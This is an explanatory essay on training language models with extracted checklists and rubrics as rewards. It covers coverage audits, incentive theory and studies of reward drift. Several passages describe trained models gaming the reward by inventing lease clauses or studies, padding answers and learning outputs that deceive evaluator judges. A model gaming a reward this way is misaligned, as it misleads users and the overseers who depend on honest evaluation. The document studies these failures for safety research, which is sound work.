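Extracted checklists lose the most on safety. Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklist scoring with two reward models, Skywork-27B and ArmoRM, on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. In the Safety category, checklist scoring got 71.4, against 93.0 for Skywork and 90.5 for ArmoRM, so it favored the wrong response about four times as often as Skywork and three times as often as ArmoRM. On Reasoning it got 88.5, while both reward models scored above 97. On Chat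 Hard, a set of difficult conversations, it got 80.7 and beat ArmoRM's 76.8.

Missing items are only one possible cause of these gaps. Developers trained the two reward models to predict preferences, whereas the checklist scores come from a general-purpose model. The comparison does not include the same general-purpose model judging without a checklist, which would have helped separate the two causes. The extractor also worked without sample responses in this test, unlike in RLCF's training. The paper cautions that RLCF is not a substitute for safety training.

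On RubricBench's roughly 80 safety pairs, DeepSeek-v3.2 chose correctly 33.8% of the time with no checklist, 31.3% with its own OpenRubric checklist, and 95.0% with the human-written one. The model could apply safety criteria when given them but failed to propose them itself.

An example from the paper suggests why. A user asks for a detailed, fetishistic description of a real celebrity's headless body. The human-written checklist requires a clear and respectful refusal. The model-written one requires dialogue, sensory detail and every action the user requested, so a refusal would fail every item. Extraction worked as intended, since the checklist describes what the user wants. As with the threatening letter to the landlord's family, the developer has to supply the missing requirement.

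### A coverage audit

A builder can measure omissions before spending anything on training. Coverage is the share of the requirements that matter for a prompt that its checklist contains, and a reference list written by people can stand in for those requirements. If the reference list has *M* requirements and the checklist matches *H* of them, the estimate is *H*/*M*, the same calculation that Zhang and colleagues use for the human items recovered. An audit could work as follows:

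1. Draw about 100 prompts at random from the training set and run the extractor on them. Audit safety-sensitive prompts as a separate sample, since a random draw may contain few.
2. Have two people list the requirements for each prompt from the instruction alone, before they see the checklist. They apply the rejection test and mark each requirement as stated or unstated.
3. Merge the two lists, and set aside any requirement on which the two people still disagree after discussing it.
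4. For each remaining requirement, look for a checklist item that would accept and reject the same responses. Record a vaguer item as a partial match, not as a hit.
5. Calculate coverage separately for stated and unstated requirements, and count the items that match nothing.

Suppose that, for the landlord email checklist described earlier, the annotators agree on four unstated requirements: the email invents no facts, asks for a repair date, gives no dangerous advice and is a finished email, not an outline. For the earlier checklist for the question about dyspraxia in the fire service, they agree on two: the explanation is correct and follows a logical order.

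| Prompt | Stated requirements covered | Unstated requirements covered | Items matching nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord email | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Dyspraxia question | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Both | 5 of 5 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 9 |

Overall coverage is 6 of 11, or 55%, which is close to the best result in RubricBench. This combined figure doesn't show that coverage of unstated requirements is only 17%. The three unmatched items are that the text should cover several effects, leave out irrelevant information and be concise. Someone should read such items before dismissing them, because an extractor sometimes finds a requirement that the annotators missed and that belongs on the reference list.

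Partial matches need a further test. To check whether a judge takes "explains" on the dyspraxia checklist to require correctness, the builder can add a false statement to a good response and grade both versions. If the reward barely changes, the correctness requirement is effectively missing.

A language model can do the matching on a larger sample, but with agreement as low as the 79% in RubricBench, people should check some of its decisions. With 300 unstated requirements and coverage near 50%, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way if requirements were missed independently. It is somewhat larger because requirements from the same prompt tend to be missed together. The builder should repeat the audit after changing the extractor. According to Chen, Han and colleagues, the GER-Eval study found that a model's rubrics are consistent with one another but differ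 considerably from other models' rubrics.

The main limit of the audit is that human lists are incomplete too. Zhang and colleagues intended theirs to contain only essential conditions, and their reviewer removed items that lacked agreement. In one of their cases, both responses satisfied every human item, so the list could not separate them. Human lists can also be debatable. One user asked what 120,000 would amount to in savings after 30 years but gave no interest rate. The annotators required the response to ask for the rate and not to guess, but many users would be happy with an estimate based on a stated assumption of 3%.

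The overlap between annotators gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Suppose one person lists six unstated requirements across a few prompts and another lists five, with three in common, so together they have found eight. The second person found half of the first person's six. If they also found half of all the requirements, their five imply a total of ten, two of which neither person listed. This calculation assumes that the two people miss things independently. In practice, people tend to take the same things for granted, so the true number is probably higher. An extractor trained on human writing is likely to miss some of the same requirements, in which case its measured coverage is too high.

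## Why rewarding only the listed items can lower the rest

An audit shows which qualities a checklist omits, but not how training will affect them. They can improve, stay roughly level or get worse, depending largely on how each one varies with the listed items across the model's responses.

### How a group of two reinforces an invention

Suppose that the true quality of a response *y* is the sum of two parts:

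$$q(y)=\ell(y)+u(y)$$

Here *ℓ* is quality on the listed items and *u* is quality on everything the checklist leaves out. A user's judgment is rarely a simple sum, since one false statement can spoil an otherwise good email, but a sum is enough to show the mechanism. The reward *r* depends only on *ℓ*.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured something similar, using rubrics for medical questions rather than checklists extracted from instructions. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming one more concrete item, without analyzing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points.

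Suppose the model writes two responses to the tenant's request. Response A is accurate but runs to 170 words, so it meets three of the four items and scores 0.75. Response B meets all four items in 120 words and scores 1.0, but it cites "clause 14 of our lease", which the model invented. The tenant would surely prefer A, which only needs trimming. But in a GRPO group of these two responses, A gets an advantage of −1 and B gets +1, so the update makes every token of A less likely and every token of B more likely, including the invented clause.

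Whether a model learns to invent clauses depends on the average over many such groups, because in another group the email with the invention may be the long one. Suppose 70% of the base model's emails are like A, 10% are like B, and 20% are like a third email, C, which meets all four items and invents nothing. A group containing A and B reinforces B, and one containing A and C reinforces C. B and C score the same, so a group containing only those two changes nothing, and no group in this mix makes B less likely.

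A simple model of training gives the general rule. Let training multiply the base model's probability of each response, *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*), by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$p_\eta(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}p_0(y')\,e^{\eta r(y')}}$$

The number *η* measures how hard training pushes, and it is zero for the base model. Differentiating the average unlisted quality with respect to *η* gives

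$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[u]=\mathbb{E}_\eta[ru]-\mathbb{E}_\eta[r]\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[u]=\mathrm{Cov}_\eta(r,u)$$

Training therefore raises average unlisted quality if responses with higher rewards tend to have higher unlisted quality, and lowers it if they tend to have lower unlisted quality. In the landlord example, emails with an invented clause receive an average reward of 1.0, compared with 0.81 for the others, so training increases the share of emails with invented clauses.

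### When unlisted quality rises, wanders or falls

Rewarding the listed items also improves unlisted qualities when both depend on the same skill. A model that learns to keep track of everything the tenant asked for may also stop contradicting itself. If the base model invents clauses mainly in long emails, rewarding short emails will reduce the number of invented clauses, even though the checklist doesn't mention them.

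If the covariance is zero, the reward itself doesn't push unlisted quality in either direction, but that quality can still change. Each batch contains a limited number of responses, so the higher-scoring ones may by chance be slightly more or less accurate, which can push the model's accuracy up in some batches and down in others. A weight change that improves one quality can also disturb an unrelated one.

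Unlisted quality falls when it competes with the listed items for something:

- Length: under a 150-word limit, an honest explanation of what the tenant does and doesn't know takes space that a short false citation saves.
- Effort: a model with a limited budget for reasoning can spend it on checking its claims or on covering more items.
- Caution: an email can date the earlier requests only by inventing the dates. If the judge gives more credit to a dated mention, the reward favors invention.

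A long rubric can make listed items compete with unlisted ones even without a length limit. Many rubrics have mostly presence items, which a response satisfies by including something, and few absence items, which it satisfies by avoiding something or being correct. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) argues that this imbalance arises because people can list what an answer must contain but not all the ways it can go wrong. Under such a rubric, each extra sentence might satisfy another item and is unlikely to lose credit, so answers become padded and error-prone. The paper discusses rubrics in general, but the landlord checklist also consists largely of presence items.

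A builder can look for these relationships before training by sampling perhaps 16 base-model responses per prompt and scoring each on the checklist. A separate judge that hasn't seen the checklist then scores the unlisted qualities. The comparison should be among responses to the same prompt, as in GRPO, because easy prompts can raise both scores and hide a conflict between them.

| Evidence | Same skill | No link | Competition |
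|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted quality of higher-reward responses to the same prompt | Higher | About the same | Lower |
| Training runs with different random seeds | Mostly rise | Move in different directions | Mostly fall |
| Relaxing a shared limit, such as length | Little effect | Little effect | Smaller fall |

The first test covers only what the base model already writes, so it can miss a trick that the policy learns later. Repeated runs are more informative but take much more compute. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on rubrics lowered quality on unrewarded criteria in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it in writing, so the same method can have different effects on different kinds of task.

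That study also tested whether length explained the lower score in medicine, where training had made answers four times as long. Halving the response limit made them 42% shorter, but the score on physicians' criteria was still only 27.1, compared with 26.0 under the original limit and 54.1 before training. This is evidence against length as the main cause, although the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

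### Holmstrom and Milgrom on unmeasured tasks

Economists had analyzed the same problem in employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a principal, such as an employer, who pays an agent to do several tasks but cannot measure all of them equally well. One of their examples is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills the tests measure and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

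Suppose the agent puts effort *t*<sub>1</sub> into the measured task and *t*<sub>2</sub> into the unmeasured one, at a personal cost *C*(*t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>). The model assumes that:

- pay is a linear function of measured performance;
- the cost function is strictly convex, so further effort becomes steadily more burdensome;
- the agent chooses whatever is best for them given the pay;
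- in the teaching example, the agent does some of the unmeasured work without being paid for it.

The agent adds effort to each task until the cost of a little more equals the pay for it. The unmeasured task pays nothing, so the agent stops where its marginal cost, *C*<sub>2</sub>, is zero. If higher pay raises *t*<sub>1</sub>, then *t*<sub>2</sub> must adjust to keep *C*<sub>2</sub> at zero. Differentiating that condition gives

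$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1}=-\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

*C*<sub>22</sub> is positive because the cost is convex, so the sign depends on *C*<sub>12</sub>, which measures how effort on one task changes the marginal cost of effort on the other. The tasks are usually called substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other, and complements if it lowers it (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, 2026). Paying for basic skills therefore reduces creative teaching if the two are substitutes and increases it if they are complements. If *C*<sub>12</sub> is zero, creative teaching stays the same.

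In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the contractor's cost depends only on his total hours, that he will work some hours without a bonus, and that the job is worthless if he gives no attention to the unmeasured part. Under these assumptions, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time.

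An hour of work takes the same effort from the contractor whichever task he spends it on. Under a flat fee, he therefore doesn't mind how he divides his hours, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. But if the homeowner offers a bonus for punctuality, however small, he spends all his hours on that task and the job ends up worthless.

In checklist training, the equivalent of the flat fee would be not using the checklist as a reward. That conclusion is too strong for most builders because it holds only if the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes. The sign rule is more useful because it applies whether the tasks are substitutes or complements.

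### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied how bad the outcome can be when a machine optimizes an incomplete objective. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The machine's proxy objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. Every attribute uses some of a limited resource, and each has a lower bound.

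Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles at some final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lower bound. If one were above its bound, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a listed attribute, and get a higher proxy score, so the optimization would not have settled.

The second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually brings the person's utility below any given level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Without these conditions, low values of the omitted attributes might be acceptable if their lower bounds were mild or the gains elsewhere were large.

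The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those that meet a chosen minimum utility. From there, the machine can still raise a listed attribute by lowering an omitted one. Some possible state therefore scores higher than every acceptable state, so a machine that fully optimizes the proxy must end up in an unacceptable one. Under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to guarantee this, meaning that the more of an attribute there is, the less utility another unit of resource adds.

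The paper's example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. With 5 of each, utility is 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the machine maximizes it by raising each to about 7.1 and letting the other two drop to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1 while utility falls from 20 to 14.1, even if no attribute can go below zero. In the paper's own simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, utility first rises, then levels off and falls. An early improvement in overall quality is therefore weak evidence that further training is safe.

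### What is scarce when a model writes text

Both results depend on scarcity. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) recorded a concern about how well the paper's results apply to real settings. The concern is reasonable for text generation because a model does not get tired, a true sentence does not necessarily take more computation to write than a false one, and GRPO does not penalize the model for effort.

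Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to trained AI systems. They take finite resources as an axiom because all inference uses finite computation, and they model a system that divides a fixed budget among qualities. A parameter *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the reward, rather than the designer's real goal, drives the system's behavior. The system gives each listed quality a mixture of the reward's weight and the true weight, but gives an unlisted quality only (1 − *λ*) times its true weight. They prove that the system never puts more effort into unlisted qualities than the ideal allocation would, and usually puts in less.

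Suppose one listed and one unlisted quality matter equally, the reward weight equals the true weight, *λ* is one half, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The unlisted quality then gets 20% of the effort budget instead of the ideal 50%. But the theorem compares the trained system with an ideal one, not with the base model, which may also have fallen short of the ideal. It predicts that the unlisted quality will fall during training only if training raises *λ* and the budget does not grow enough to compensate.

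Listed and unlisted requirements are also unlikely to compete much for computation if the budget has plenty of slack. The scarce resources are more likely to be words under a limit, the reader's attention, and knowledge. Knowledge matters most for truth. If the user never supplied the lease, the model can't cite it correctly even with more effort, so it must leave the clause out or invent one.

The base model also rarely performs at its limit. It can often make an email both shorter and more accurate. When it does, listed and unlisted quality rise together for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern optimization carried to its end, whereas real training runs stop after a limited number of steps.

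A checklist also differs from their proxy because a yes/no item has a maximum score, while their proofs assume that more of a listed attribute always raises the score. Once an email is under 150 words, shortening it further doesn't raise the score, so the model gains no reward by giving up accuracy for brevity. The first proof fails at this step. A short checklist that the model can fully satisfy with an honest response therefore need not lower the unlisted qualities. The theorems apply better to long rubrics, which nearly always have another item to satisfy, and to items that the model can satisfy only by inventing something.

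### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

The penalty for moving away from the base model, which GRPO and many other methods can include, is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities differ from the base model's. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

where *β* sets the size of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy for this objective is the base model with each response's probability multiplied by *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup> and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the earlier formula with *η* = 1/*β*.

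With a KL penalty, training in principle multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so their ratio stays as it was in the base model. Among emails that satisfy all four items, the share with an invented clause would then be the same as before training.

The penalty does not prevent the fall that comes from competition, because it still allows the policy to move from lower-scoring responses to higher-scoring ones. For the mix of emails described earlier, the formula gives these results:

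| *β* | Emails meeting all four items | Emails with an invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 35% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 28% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 33% |

Every row has one B for every two Cs. Inventions still become more common because the accurate but overlong emails disappear. A larger *β* limits both the damage and the improvement on the listed items, and no value of *β* gives the improvement without the damage.

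These values do not carry over directly to training runs. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that GRPO and similar algorithms only approximate this objective, and a run can end long before it reaches the best policy. In the medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which by default used no KL penalty, setting *β* to 0.04 protected the qualities the rubric left out by stopping the policy from learning, so both its rubric score and its quality on the physicians' criteria stayed close to the untrained model's.

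Early stopping may work about as well as a KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a finding by Gao and colleagues, who compared explicit KL penalties with stopping training once the policy had moved the same distance. The penalties gave more proxy reward but no additional true reward.

A checklist reward is safer than some others in one respect: it lies between 0 and 1, so no single response can raise a policy's average reward enormously. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can get an enormous average reward while staying extremely close to the base model, and its true utility may be no higher than the base model's. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but occasionally produces an output with a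 huge error in its favor.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that, with light-tailed errors, a weak enough penalty allows true utility to grow without limit. The proof assumes that the error is independent of true utility, which they say does not seem to hold in practice. An incomplete checklist violates this assumption almost by construction, because the reward's error comes from the unlisted part, *u*, which is a component of true quality.

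### Whether unlisted virtues survive by inertia

A developer might reply that this matters little for a well-trained base model, which already writes coherent, mostly truthful emails. The checklist doesn't penalize truthfulness, so there is no obvious reason why a brief round of training would remove it.

The formal work supports this reply up to a point. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that agents do some useful work without being paid for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility if the machine leaves the omitted attributes unchanged and the proxy values the listed ones as the person does. Inertia is therefore the condition that would make an incomplete checklist harmless. It is most plausible for qualities unrelated to the listed items, in a short training run that stays near the base model.

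But inertia preserves a quality only when no incentive works against it. In the contractor example, attention to detail survives under a flat fee and disappears once another task earns a bonus. Similarly, a base model may prefer honest emails nine times out of ten, but GRPO compares the responses it samples, and whenever B appears beside A, the update favors B. The original preference matters less as these updates accumulate, because later responses come from the updated policy.

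Experiments show that models do not always keep their good habits when trained with rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions and found that judges who saw no rubric preferred the base model, even when a strong judge had provided the reward during training. These rubrics are longer and more focused on content than a typical extracted checklist, so the result does not show whether, or how quickly, the landlord model would lose its honesty.

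If training leaves a behavior unchanged, the trained model will also show it only as often as the base model did. For example, if the base model's messages to a landlord rarely include a request for a repair date, the trained model's messages will rarely include one either.

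## Detecting a fall in unlisted quality during training

Drift is a fall in unlisted quality while the checklist reward rises. To detect it, a developer needs to test several checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training) with measurements that don't depend on the checklist. The reward curve can't reveal drift, because it can rise in the same way whether a model that writes emails for landlords is writing better ones or has started inventing lease clauses.

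Mahmoud and colleagues ran the fullest test of such measurements, using medical and science rubrics that models wrote with the help of reference responses. These rubrics differ from checklists extracted from instructions and are much longer, with about 26 items per prompt.

### Four training runs and a panel of judges

For both medicine and science, Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. These four main runs all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used GRPO with a small KL penalty (*β* = 0.01). The prompts and rubrics came from RubricHub, a widely used collection. There were 12,519 training prompts in medicine and 19,806 in science.

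Each judge's strength was measured by comparing its verdicts on individual items with the majority vote of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The strong judge agreed with the majority on about 92% of items in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors were in giving credit that the response hadn't earned. The three frontier models then served as a panel for evaluating the policies, and they never supplied the training reward.

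This design allows two comparisons, each of which changes only one thing.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | What a disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge and panel, both using the rubric | Responses and rubric | The judge | Judge error |
| Panel with the rubric and panel without it | Responses and judges | The rubric | An incomplete rubric |

The second comparison is harder to interpret than the first. Without the checklist, the panel might reject a landlord email because it cites an invented clause, but it might also reject it for a reason the tenant doesn't share.

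### What the panel preferred without the rubric

In the rubric-free comparison, each panel judge received a question with one answer from the base model and one from the trained model, and scored both answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and then overall. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated each comparison with the answers in the opposite order and averaged the scores.

In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when judging without it.

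| Dimension | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The result doesn't depend on one unusual judge, since each of the three preferred the base model on at least 68% of prompts.

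Overall quality fell in all four runs, and fell further with the weak judge. In medicine, GPT-5.4's scores dropped by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they dropped by 1.65 and 0.31. The strong judge therefore prevented more than half of the fall in medicine and about four-fifths of it in science. Some of the remaining fall may still be judge error, because the strong judge was not perfect. But judge error can't explain why the panel itself reversed its preference once the rubric was removed.

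Testing with a second set of rubrics did not reveal the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, which they had not used in training. The strong-judge policy's rubric score rose from 0.214 to 0.316. But when the panel compared answers to HealthBench questions without using a rubric, it preferred the base model on 57% of the prompts that didn't end in a tie. Like the training rubrics, HealthBench's rubrics mostly reward answers for including things, so they miss the same faults.

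The fall in overall quality was smaller on HealthBench questions, at 0.24 points. This may be because answers grew less on these questions, by a factor of 1.7 instead of nearly three. The paper describes the smaller fall as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but that explanation is less likely because neither the policy nor the rubric-free judges were given those rubrics.

### Presence items and absence items

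To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 rubric items by what the judge has to check. Items that check whether something is present carried 90.2% of the weight. Specific assertions, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, made up about half of the total. Items that check whether something is absent, including those about correctness, carried only 8.6%. The remaining items fit neither group.

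One reason for the imbalance is that errors are hard to list in advance. A model writing the landlord email could invent a clause, a law, an inspector's visit or a child with pneumonia, and nobody would think to forbid each of these.

Experts face the same difficulty. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) includes a human-written rubric for a chemistry question about making a compound from glyoxal. Six of its 20 items subtract points. One penalizes expensive chemicals, and the other five penalize particular mistakes, such as proposing an aldol condensation for glyoxal. An answer with a different mistake, such as a dangerous reaction temperature, would not lose points under any of these six items.

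*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) likewise notes that the negative items in model-written rubrics cover only the errors the model anticipated. It also shows that items checking whether an answer includes certain content can reward false content. In one medical case, an answer that supplied invented studies scored 0.69, while an honest answer reporting that no trials existed scored 0.14.

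A general item, such as one forbidding medically incorrect statements, can cover many errors at once. But items that require the judge to verify correctness carried only 3.6% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed.

During training, the satisfaction rate of presence items rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while that of absence items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which a model can satisfy by adding a stock sentence about consulting a doctor. Among absence items, satisfaction fell by 6.3 points for those that forbid something but rose by 2.9 points for those about correctness, even though the rubric-free judges found the answers less accurate.

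The trained model's answers were also much longer, averaging 5,778 characters, up from 2,086 before training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt with itself across checkpoints so that differences in question difficulty would not hide the pattern. For a given prompt, answers that satisfied more presence items tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more false claims (0.20). The number of absence items satisfied had almost no correlation with length or the number of claims.

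This evidence is only correlational. Length, claims and presence scores all rise during training, and quantities that rise together will correlate even if none of them causes the others. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance of items, which would be a more direct test. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a rival explanation, that the problem is caused by adding up separate item scores. *Eat Your Precision* came closer to a direct test by raising the weights of absence items. The resulting model beat its base model on 8.5% of medical prompts, compared with 3.1% under the original weights, so the low weight of these items is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

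### Two measures that cannot detect omission

Mahmoud and colleagues also introduced two measures for monitoring training. Both are useful, but neither can detect a missing item.

The exploitation rate measures judge error. Of the items that the training judge has newly credited since the previous checkpoint, it is the weighted share that all three panel judges reject. With the weak judge, this rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. But the panel uses the same rubric as the training judge, so an invented lease clause would not affect the rate if no rubric item covered it.

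The self-internalization gap shows when the policy stops getting better at satisfying the rubric, and it needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the measure compares the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write without the rubric as it would with it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. The training reward kept rising, so it did not show that the policy had stopped improving.

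The gap uses the policy's own rubric-guided answers as the target, so it can't detect what the rubric lacks. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, yet the panel preferred the base model to that checkpoint on 78.4% of prompts.

Other detection methods have a similar limit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants biases in the training judge and tests whether an automated detector can find the resulting hacking in the policy's responses. This tests detection of hacking caused by judge error, so success doesn't show that the detector would identify a missing requirement.

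### Is a rubric-free judge a fair standard?

The case for drift relies on the panel's overall preference, but the panel's instructions favored short answers. Judges had to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Conciseness was one of the five dimensions, and the scale for factual correctness counted errors, with 5 points for one or two and 3 for three or four. An answer three times as long with the same proportion of false claims would therefore score lower. This may be what happened, because satisfying more presence items did not correlate with the *share* of claims that were false.

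Such instructions are reasonable for medical advice, where each false claim could hurt someone. But different instructions can reverse the result. *Eat Your Precision* tested several models trained with its own experimental rewards, first using Mahmoud and colleagues' judge prompt and then one from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. With the second prompt, one model's win rate against the base model rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, and another's from 14.3% to 65.2%. Both models wrote answers of about 6,700 characters, somewhat longer than those of Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model.

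The second test did not include a model trained with the ordinary rubric reward, so it is unclear whether that model would also have won. The 78.4% figure also depends on the judge prompt as well as the answers. The increase in false claims is stronger evidence of drift because it doesn't depend on how a judge weighs accuracy against completeness.

A built-in preference for long answers is a less likely source of error here, because it would have favored the trained model. Recent studies disagree about how strong that preference is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found very little verbosity bias in 21 judges on one set of response pairs, and cautioned against generalizing from it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that verbosity still biased all five 2026 language model judges it tested, although response order hardly mattered any more. In *Judging the Judges*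 (2026), most models favored the longer response, but Claude Sonnet 4 favored the more concise one. A developer therefore has to test the particular judge and prompt for this bias.

A rubric-free judge can also be wrong about which answer is better. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* examined apparent rubric errors, where a judge without the rubric disagreed with the rubric's ranking of two answers. In its two non-medical settings, it attributed 24% of these cases to a mistake in the rubric-free comparison. A policy can also learn to fool an outside judge, which makes a high win rate misleading. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judge errors, reports that policies trained against reasoning judges wrote outputs that also deceived the stronger judge used for evaluation.

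Human raters don't share a single standard either. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians chose the better of two answers to real medical prompts. All three agreed on only 55.2% of pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance. They agreed more with one another than with the users who had rated the answers. Physicians are better able to notice a wrong dose, but users know what they wanted.

The rejection test depends on what the user would refuse if they knew of the fault, which suggests that the best standard is the preference of an informed user. For the landlord email, that means telling the tenant that clause 14 is invented before asking which email they would send. A developer could approximate this by checking the claims first and giving the results to the person or model that makes the comparison. Expert preferences are a good substitute when the main risk is error, but a poorer one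 when the purpose of the request is personal.

### Replications and comparisons by people

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between random seeds. *Eat Your Precision* partially replicated their work with the same base model, rubrics and rubric-free judge prompt, but with a different training judge and only GPT-5.4 for evaluation. With the ordinary rubric reward, the trained model beat its base model on 3.1% of medical prompts and 38.6% of science prompts. The science figure is close to the 37.6% that Mahmoud and colleagues reported for their strong-judge run. Satisfaction rose by 15.0 points for presence items and fell by 3.2 points for absence items, which is also similar to their results.

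The medical answers in this replication averaged 9,195 characters, up from 2,432. One answer about a cough includes good wishes and a sign-off, then continues with a further note, a second explanation and another list of medicines. Anyone who read a few such answers would notice the problem without a judge.

Studies in which people compared answers suggest the opposite, though they used different tasks and training methods. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics drawn from published papers. For 100 research goals, 25 machine learning experts then compared its plans with the original model's. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes allotted per judgment.

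The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of judgments. They more often rated these plans better at meeting the requirements (77.1%) and sounder (72.5%). But they more often rated the original model's plans clearer and more feasible, choosing the trained model's only 43.7% and 36.4% of the time on these criteria. This resembles the pattern in medicine, where answers were more complete but harder to use, though here the experts thought the gains outweighed the losses.

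Several features of the training may have helped. Goel and colleagues penalized plans longer than 750 words and had the judge check each item against seven general guidelines. They also tracked the policy with a stronger judge. Its scores stopped following the training judge's after about 120 steps, and they chose the checkpoint from step 100. The study doesn't show which of these measures mattered most for the experts' verdict. The majority vote of three frontier models agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus (Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which shows a limit of automated comparison.

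In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of fiction outputs and preferred the rubric-trained model 70.5% of the time. This fits the earlier finding in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that unrewarded qualities improved in writing but fell in medicine. Factual accuracy, the requirement most at risk in medicine, hardly applies to fiction because stories can include invented facts.

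Mahmoud and colleagues did have experts check the panel, and its verdicts on single rubric items agreed with the experts' about as well as experts agree with each other. But this doesn't validate the panel's overall preferences. These studies also don't establish what happens with extracted checklists. In the RLCF experiments, results on whole-response comparisons improved modestly, but those experiments used preference tuning and much shorter checklists.

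### A monitoring procedure

A developer can combine these measurements to track a checklist-trained policy from the first checkpoint:

1. **Prepare before training.** Set aside about 400 prompts and save the base model's answers to them. Write criteria for the unstated requirements most at risk, and keep these out of the reward. At least half should be absence items, since a held-out list of presence items can rise along with the reward, as it did on HealthBench.
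2. **Calibrate the judge.** Compare two sets of base-model answers, which should each win about half the time. Then add filler to some good answers and a false claim to others. If the judge prefers the padded versions or misses the false claims, change the judge or its prompt.
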